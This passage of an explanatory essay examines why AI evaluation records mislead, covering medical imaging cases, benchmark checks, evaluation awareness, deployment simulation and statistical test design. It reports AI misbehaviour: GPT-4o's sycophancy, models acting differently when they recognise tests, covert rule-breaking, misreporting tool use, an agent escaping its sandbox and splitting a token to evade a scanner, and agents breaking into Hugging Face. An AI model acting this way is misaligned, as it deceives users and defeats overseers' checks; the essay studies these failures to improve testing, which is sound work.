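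Training and testing at a single hospital might not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers noticed the differences between the scanners only when they later looked through the images by hand.

Accuracy can also rise at a new site. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* describes a network whose AUROC was 5 to 11 per cent higher on an outside collection than on its own test images, because the outside collection contained more X-rays on which human readers agreed. A network can lose accuracy over time. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, the network's AUROC fell from 0.76 on the original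 test set to 0.67 on a larger, more recent one.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away, and results can take ten weeks. Google's network for detecting diabetic eye disease was more than 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory and could in principle return a result within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the network in eleven clinics and interviewed them.

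The main problem was that the network rejected many photographs. Its designers had set a minimum image quality to protect its accuracy, but nurses were often photographing dozens of patients an hour in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. A later review in Retinal Physician puts the share between 8 and 39 per cent. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections delayed the processing of the other images, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

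The laboratory record concerned accuracy on images good enough to grade, so none of this contradicts it. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later checked that accuracy directly, following 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the network was right 94.7 per cent of the time and the regional specialists who checked its work were right 93.5 per cent of the time, a difference that chance could explain. The network found 91.4 per cent of the cases and the specialists found 84.8 per cent, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

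Accuracy therefore carried over well to real clinics, at least for this network and these patients. Retinal classifiers that differ only in their random seed can still behave differently on photographs from an unfamiliar camera. The laboratory score also could not predict how many patients would leave with a result. If a fifth of a clinic's photographs fail the quality check and the network is right on 95 per cent of the rest, only 76 per cent of all photographs lead to a correct answer on the spot.

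### A randomised trial of mammography

The strongest favourable evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested a commercial program in ordinary breast cancer screening. In 2019 Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues had reported that an earlier version of the program was about as accurate as the average of 101 radiologists on stored mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports interval cancers as the main outcome, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

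The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. According to Epocrates, AI-supported screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers and standard screening found 73.8 per cent. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

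ecancer reported that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial doesn't establish this. The two rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers, and chance alone often produces a difference of 11 between counts of that size. What the trial does show is that interval cancers were not appreciably more common with AI support, although radiologists did less reading. This is a result about radiologists working with a program, under rules that kept two readers for the riskiest mammograms. It would not justify removing the radiologists.

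### Health advice for the public

The usefulness of a language model's medical advice depends on what users tell the model and what they do with the reply. Bean and colleagues measured this effect in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each volunteer read a doctor-written description of an illness and was asked to name a condition that could explain it and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

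When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. Volunteers who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group on either measure. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* attributes the poor results to the way volunteers prompted the chatbots. Volunteers often left out symptoms that mattered, and often failed to adopt a correct suggestion when the model made one.

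Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations in which a second language model played the patient, a cheaper alternative to recruiting volunteers, predicted these failures. However, the volunteers were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain may describe it differently. The models date from 2024, and a newer one that asks more questions before answering might do better. Finding out would require another trial with people, because the models in this one already scored close to the maximum on the exam questions, which left little room to measure improvement.

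### What counts as a pass

Even a test on the right inputs misleads if it counts the wrong thing as success. The automatic checks in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified reject some correct repairs and can accept unwanted ones. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects to review 296 repairs written by AI systems. Its report, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), concludes that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the checks.

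Maintainers are not perfectly consistent. They accepted only 68 per cent of a set of human repairs that their projects had already adopted, and METR's estimate allows for this. The comparison still puts the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt each, while a human programmer would revise the code after the maintainer's comments. Maintainers often objected to untidy code and damage to other parts of the program. A record of passes predicted that a repair would satisfy the checks, but maintainers would accept such a repair only about half the time.

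OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

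OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests run before the update's release. The offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. The company had also given the update to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none named sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision.

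The trial with real users is the most instructive part. Its prompts came from actual use, so they were representative, but the trial measured whether users liked the update, and people tend to like flattery. A larger sample would only have confirmed that users liked it. The same kind of signal that hid the sycophancy in the trial had also helped to cause it during training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

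### Models that recognise a test

The cases so far did not depend on the network recognising that it was being tested. A model that does recognise a test, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently during it, so its record can be misleading even if the questions are realistic in content and the scoring is right.

The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it a transcript and ask which one it comes from. Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Both did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats.

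Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report three measures for a later model, GPT-5.2, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The first puts the same direct question to a separate copy of the model. The other two use programs to search the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. One program looked for statements that somebody was testing the model's alignment, and the other looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the work will be overseen or scored.

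| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

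The model could recognise nearly every test when asked, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model fails with probability p when it thinks that the conversation is real, and never fails when it thinks it is in a test. Let a be the probability that it takes a conversation for a test. Its failure rate is then

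(1 − a)p

The table puts a at about 99.9 per cent for a test and 5.4 per cent for real use. With those values and a p of 10 per cent, the model would fail on 0.01 per cent of test questions and 9.5 per cent of real ones, and would have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record on 1,000 test questions. No one has shown that a commercial model behaves this way. The calculation also assumes that the model judges whether it is being tested without being prompted, whereas the values of a come from asking it.

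Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence than correlations. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3. But the trained models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers changed this reasoning, covert actions became more common if it did not describe the situation as a test, and less common if it did. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, though the experiment doesn't suggest that all of it does.

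In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic reported that misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests when it suppressed internal features associated with artificial or suspicious scenarios. Such interventions can disturb a model in other ways too, so lost awareness of being tested may not explain the whole increase. Hua and colleagues reduced this uncertainty in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) by building a model whose behaviour in use they knew. They trained it to add a certain kind of annotation to its programs in tests but not in real use. When they steered its internal activity away from the idea of a test, it wrote programs as it would in use, even when a cue for a test was present. The experiment shows that the technique can work on one harmless, deliberately trained habit.

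Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, conclude in a later post that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, and cite the work on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, a statement of awareness doesn't prove that the model acted on it. A model that recognises a competition mathematics question, for example, has little reason to answer it differently. Williams and colleagues had a monitor judge whether stated awareness influenced the model's decision. The monitor found such influence more often in alignment tests than in conversations based on real use, but not in every case.

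A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. In the tests for cheating, GPT-5.2 could identify every transcript as a test but stated that it was an alignment test in only 1.2 per cent of them. A developer who discards the transcripts in which a model mentions a test will therefore keep many that the model could have recognised as tests.

### Forecasts from real conversations

Real conversations contain few of the cues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues took stored ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of tools. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they graded its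 real conversations in the same way and compared the two rates.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. So the method removes most of the cues, at least for ordinary chats.

The researchers fixed their main forecast, for GPT-5.4, before they looked at the measured outcomes, but they used a version of their pipeline that they had updated after the release. Together with reconstructed forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, this gave 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the forecast usually got the direction right. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts for, the forecast got the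 direction right in 12 of 13 such changes, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was about as good overall as the simulation. The simulation beat it on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Many rates had hardly changed, but for those that had changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in 8 cases out of 11. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model differs from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

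The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 write replies to conversations from its own deployment. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for its rate of misbehaviour in conversations taken from GPT-5.2's users, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate in conversations from its own users, and r(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

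r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4)/r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures the difference between the simulation and the real service. The second factor caused most of the large errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a technical difference in how they generated the replies, which they say they have since corrected. No forecast made after the correction has shown how much it helps.

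The observed rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week during a single model's deployment than between that model and its successor, partly because OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany every conversation. The rates also cover only part of actual use, since the data exclude business customers, conversations with attached files and people who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

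Outsiders can't obtain such conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents and tools as for the others. WildChat's old and mostly short conversations contain little that helps predict how an agent will behave.

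Sheahan and Carroll also compared 11 models' rates of misbehaviour on WildChat with their scores on Petri, Anthropic's program for generating artificial high-stakes tests. The order was the same for 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Artificial tests may therefore rank models well even if the models can recognise them as tests. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common faults, such as invented facts, may dominate both scores, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour.

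Rare failures are difficult to detect by sampling. By the rule of three, a simulation of 100,000 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of revealing a failure that occurs three times in 100,000. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### Incidents with long-running agents

Researchers can't simply rerun an agent's hours-long session on live systems to make a forecast, because the agent might cause the harm they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the replies of the agent's tools. When the simulator had access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls, a judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without that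 access, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes what can happen when tests are too short. It concerns an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use by employees, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI says its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. The post doesn't name those evaluations or give the model's scores on them, so readers can't tell whether the model had a clean record or had failed them in other ways.

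In one internal evaluation, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. It was told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but under the public benchmark's rules, submissions are made on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case, a scanner detected a password-like token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. It said openly that this was to get past the scanner.

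Short tests are a poor guide to how a persistent model behaves in long sessions, even if its tendencies stay the same. If each attempt to get round a restriction has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, a model that stops after one attempt succeeds in 1 per cent of sessions, while one that makes 200 independent attempts succeeds at least once in 87 per cent of them.

OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. A replay of known failures is weak evidence about new ones. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use. This is better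 evidence because the tasks were new, but the post doesn't say how many sessions there were, which is needed to calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

That same month, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, that testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. A score that counted only the tasks the agents solved would not have reflected the break-in.

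## How to design evaluations that predict more

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. It expects a million requests a day and will tolerate one serious failure in 100,000 requests, or ten a day. By the rule of three, it needs about 300,000 independent trials without a serious failure. That is less than a third of a day's traffic, so running enough trials should not be very hard. Making them resemble what customers will send, and noticing the failures when they occur, is harder.

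### Stating the claim before the test

People can cite one clean record for many claims, most of which it doesn't justify. The company should therefore write down, before testing, which inputs its claim covers, what counts as a failure, what failure rate it will accept and how confident it wants to be. For example, it might want 95 per cent confidence that, on requests like last month's, fewer than one reply in 100,000 will reveal another customer's data or pay an undeserved refund.

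The length of the test follows from the claim. Kaur gives a formula for telling a risky model from an acceptable one. Let p be the risky model's failure rate and rp the acceptable model's, with r between 0 and 1. For a clean result to multiply the odds in favour of the acceptable model by k, the test needs about

n ≈ ln k / [p(1 − r)]

independent trials. Suppose the acceptable model fails half as often as the risky one. With 100,000 trials, a clean result can then double the odds only if the risky model fails more than about 1.4 times in 100,000. For rarer failures, Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

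Allowing no failures also rejects some good models. An assistant that fails once in a million requests, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. The company could instead allow one failure in about 474,000 trials, which gives the same confidence and lowers the chance of rejecting the good assistant to about 8 per cent. But it has to choose between the two tests before it starts. If it plans 300,000 trials and extends to 474,000 only after seeing one failure, an assistant exactly at the tolerated limit will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

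### Construct validity

A test can be long enough and still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, measured whether users liked the model. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the quality the test is supposed to measure.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most (78.2 per cent) had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent had any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0 per cent had statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that companies never submitted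 to a conference.

One example in Bean and colleagues' review is AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators, so the numbers in its problems are easy to work with. A good score therefore doesn't predict how a model will do with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend sampling items from a defined range of tasks, testing component skills separately, and checking whether errors are related to the skill being tested. A model may fail a school arithmetic problem, for instance, because it misread the text. These measures mostly take expert time. They counted how often benchmark designers follow such practices, but didn't test whether doing so makes benchmarks predict better.

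*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis, estimates a few underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores. It treats a model's size as an influence on its capabilities, and each score as a combination of capabilities and measurement error. These estimates predicted scores on left-out tasks better than an existing method that ignores measurement error.

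### Leaving out whole sources

A random split puts examples from the same source into both the training and the test set, so a network can score well by recognising the source. The X-ray network that could tell two hospitals apart did this. A developer can measure this effect by leaving a whole source out of training and testing on it.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Of the 17 collections that supplied the 105,000 prompts, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a prompt's source often revealed whether it was malicious. The main classifier used the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and had an AUROC of 0.997 on an ordinary test set. Fomin then trained it on all the collections but one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated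 this for every collection. The AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the classifier ranked 88 in 1,000 pairs of malicious and harmless prompts in the wrong order, up from 3.

Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, because those scores may not be on the same scale. But accuracy also fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points on each of the six collections that had their own test sets. Across four language models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower than in ordinary cross-validation, which splits the data randomly into parts and uses each part in turn as the test set. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, did not close the gap.

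Training a simple classifier 17 times takes little compute, but pretraining a large language model 17 times would take far too much to be practical. Testing on only 17 sources also limits what can be concluded. Even if the classifier had done well on all 17 collections, the upper bound on the share of new sources where it does badly would still be 16 per cent, and that bound would hold only if the 17 were a random sample of the sources it will be used on.

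### Stress tests for suspected shortcuts

Leaving out a source doesn't reveal a shortcut that every source contains. A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can write items on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit test items slightly, in ways that changed the right answer. In one item, the task is to judge whether a sentence about two dogs face to face is true of a pair of photographs. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the sentence false. A model that relies on the general look of the item will keep answering "true". A contrast set is a group of such variations on one item, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every variation right.

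Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten collections of language tasks, and the performance of leading models fell by up to 25 per cent. Consistency, which requires a model to be right on every variation in a set, is a stricter measure than accuracy. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time on each of four variations, and its errors are independent, it is consistent on only 66 per cent of the sets.

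Writing 1,000 items often took about a week of one person's work. The experts wrote them without consulting a model, so that the items wouldn't reflect that model's peculiarities. Gardner and colleagues accept that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". Failure can show that a model uses the wrong rule, but success doesn't prove that it uses the right one, since nobody can write every possible variation.

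CheckList, a method from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), helps testers think of what to try. It is a grid with abilities, such as handling negation or names, in the rows and types of test in the columns. Some tests are simple items with known answers. Others change an input in a way that should leave the output unchanged or move it in a known direction. For instance, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline should not change whether a program classifies the message as positive. Tests that change an input don't require anyone to know the right answers in advance, so a company can run them on its customers' actual messages.

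Three commercial programs for classifying opinions failed on 90 to 100 per cent of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". A research model, RoBERTa, was 94.8 per cent accurate on an ordinary test and failed on only 7.2 per cent of those sentences, but it failed on 54.8 per cent of exchanges such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." These systems date from 2019, so the failure rates are out of date, but the method of testing each kind of sentence separately doesn't depend on them.

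In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. This is good evidence that CheckList helps people find bugs. However, a model's failure rate on CheckList tests doesn't estimate how often it will fail in ordinary use, because a template can produce hundreds of nearly identical sentences that customers rarely write.

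### Worst groups and repeated training runs

A good average can hide bad results for a small group, such as the blond men whom the hair-colour network misclassified. Developers can report the worst group's score next to the average, but they need enough items from each group. They would need about 600 clean trials per group, or 12,000 in all, to show with 95 per cent confidence overall that the failure rate is below 1 per cent in every one of 20 groups. Showing that the average failure rate is below 1 per cent, with the same confidence, takes 300 clean trials.

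The lowest of many scores tends to be low partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 95 per cent in each of 20 groups of 100 items, the worst group will typically score about 91 per cent.

A record also covers only the network that was tested. A company that retrains its assistant every month and keeps citing an old record is in effect making a claim about its training procedure. Networks trained by the same procedure can behave very differently on a stress test, as the hundred copies of BERT did. To support a claim about the procedure, the company has to train several copies and run the stress tests on each. Even if ten copies all do well, the upper bound on the share of bad copies is still 26 per cent. When training is expensive, it is cheaper to limit the claim to the network that customers will use and to test each new one.

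### Private and fresh questions

Published questions end up in training data, and developers gradually adapt their methods to a popular test even if no model has seen its answers. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret. When researchers wrote new arithmetic problems to match GSM8k, they found that some models' GSM8k scores were inflated, which shows that keeping questions secret can help.

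Keeping a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to find its mistakes. Auditors found the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified because they could examine its problems. A test maker can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing each batch of questions after its last use. Programs can also generate fresh questions easily, although new numbers in an old template test less than a new problem does.

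### Predicting success item by item

Users can't tell from an average score which questions a model will get wrong. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predict success on a single question from the demands it makes. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". For example, in one puzzle Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look might have level 4 for understanding what other people believe and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

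GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales and estimated how hard each answer would be to guess. Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict success from GPT-4o's 19 numbers for each question. They compared it with two methods that use the text of the question. The table gives each method's average AUROC for telling the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

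| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | Left-out tasks | Left-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Text, as an average of word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The demand levels predict better than the fine-tuned model only on unfamiliar material, where a developer most needs good predictions. Even so, prediction scores for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on left-out benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training questions covered too few combinations of demands and included too few that were hard for the strongest models. The shortage of hard questions is probably worse for today's models. These figures come from the 2025 preprint. AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* reports that *Nature* published the study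 in 2026.

Once the questions have their levels, training the predictor takes about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The predictor's probabilities were off by about one percentage point on average for familiar tasks and four for left-out benchmarks. That is accurate enough to decide which questions to pass to a person, but far too coarse to check for one serious failure in 100,000. The method predicts only whether an answer will be correct, so a developer would need new scales to predict whether it will be harmful.

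### Releasing in stages

No test set contains everything that customers will send. In a staged release, the company keeps testing on real requests while limiting the damage from failures. It might send a random 1 per cent of requests to the new assistant, look for failures, and raise the share only if the results are good.

At a million requests a day, a release to 1 per cent of traffic covers 10,000 requests a day, so reaching 300,000 takes 30 days. If the assistant fails once in 1,000 requests, there will be about ten serious failures on the first day, instead of the 1,000 expected under a full release, and the company will almost certainly notice the problem. If it fails once in 10,000, there is a 37 per cent chance of no serious failures on the first day, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of none in the first week.

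These figures assume that the company detects every failure. If its reviewers and monitoring programs notice only half of them, it needs twice as many requests to establish the same bound. The company must also look for the right kind of failure. A staged release shows fewer signs of being a test than a longer trial before release would, but it does not protect against a failure that would be intolerable even once.

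### When a record expires

An evaluation record applies to one set of weights used with particular instructions and tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much the tools matter. On a security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of one common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Similarly, tests run before the support assistant could issue refunds are no evidence about how it will handle them.

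A model that learns while people use it can change without a new release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason, so it gradually learns to refuse less. After six months, its original record of refusals no longer matches how it behaves.

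For models that keep learning after evaluation, the article's remedies include a limit on how far a model may drift before someone retests it, a log of what it has learned, and an expiry date for each evaluation. None of these is fully developed, and frequent retesting could teach such a model to pass tests. According to the article, this kind of learning is still some way off for frontier models.

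Even if a model's weights stay fixed, an evaluation can become outdated when the users or instructions change, as the weekly swings in OpenAI's measured rates of misbehaviour showed. The article is therefore too generous in treating an evaluation as valid until the next update. The company should retest the assistant at regular intervals, as well as whenever it changes the weights, instructions or tools.

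### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some of its steps rest on tests, and others depend on the system's design, monitoring or limits to access. More testing strengthens only the steps that rest on tests. If a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its test requests left out an important kind of use, more clean trials from the same source can't make it more than 90 per cent sure that the argument holds.

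Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations should not be the main assurance against catastrophic risks. Safety cases for such risks often assume that a model cannot do harm with a capability it didn't show in tests, and that warning signs will appear before a dangerous capability does. They reject the first assumption because, although success proves that a model has a capability, failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right tools or prompts. They reject the second because a capability and its supposed warning sign could appear at the same time.

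Barnett and Thiergart think that tests could in principle settle whether people can misuse a current model, provided the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out its abilities, for example because they have a version without safety training. Such tests can't settle the question for a system that pursues its own aims, which might use abilities that no tester had found, or do badly on purpose. Some researchers propose fine-tuning the model on examples of success to overcome deliberate failure. Barnett and Thiergart answer that people can't supply examples of attacks that nobody has thought of.

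Kaur takes the opposite emphasis, though without addressing Barnett and Thiergart's paper, and argues that safety tests are informative about a definite set of claims, which testers can calculate. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Barnett and Thiergart accept statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set as the test, and Kaur accepts that claims about very rare harms must rest on other evidence. A clean test puts an upper limit on how often a model fails on a stated distribution, but not on what the model could do with better tools or a reason to try harder. Tests can therefore provide most of the evidence for a claim about ordinary errors in a product, but not for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability or a hidden aim.

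Evidence from inside the network could help with such claims. Lee and colleagues want interpretability to count as a form of evaluation, but only where its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Few forecasts based on a network's internals have met that standard so far.

### What 300,000 clean trials leave open

Suppose the support assistant has now passed 300,000 trials on requests drawn at random from last month's records, at most one from each customer. The claim about requests of that kind is well supported, but several other claims are still unsettled.

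| Gap in the record | Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The program that grades the replies misses half of the serious failures | Plant known failures to measure how many it misses | 600,000 trials for the same bound |
| One request in 1,000 is in Welsh, so the test had only about 300 of them and the bound for Welsh is 1 per cent | Sample Welsh requests separately | 300,000 more trials for the same bound as overall |
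| The assistant may pay a refund whenever a message contains an order number | Contrast sets in which only the purchase date changes | About a person-week per 1,000 items; finds only suspected shortcuts |
| The company will soon serve a new country | Leave one existing country out of training and test on it | An extra training run for each country left out |
| Fraudsters will adapt their messages | Red-teaming by people who can also adapt | No failure rate for real attackers |
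| The assistant may behave differently in tests | Staged release with monitoring | 30 days at 1 per cent of traffic |
| The company changes the model or its tools | Retest before release | Up to 300,000 new trials each time |

The company can also reduce how much it needs to prove about the assistant by changing the system. If the payment software rejects any refund larger than the original purchase, no reply from the assistant can cause an overpayment of that kind, and the company doesn't need to estimate how often the assistant would attempt one.

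A monitor that blocks bad replies also reduces the amount of testing needed. If the assistant fails at most once in 10,000 requests and the monitor misses at most a tenth of those failures, at most one serious failure in 100,000 requests reaches a customer. To have 95 per cent confidence in both figures at once, the company can allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error for each. It then needs about 37,000 clean trials of the assistant, and the monitor has to catch all of 36 test failures.

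The 36 failures must resemble those the assistant would really produce, which are hard to collect because they are rare. Failures that testers invent may be easier to catch. If the monitor is a language model with the same shortcut as the assistant, it may catch all 36 invented failures and still approve an undeserved refund because the message contains an order number.
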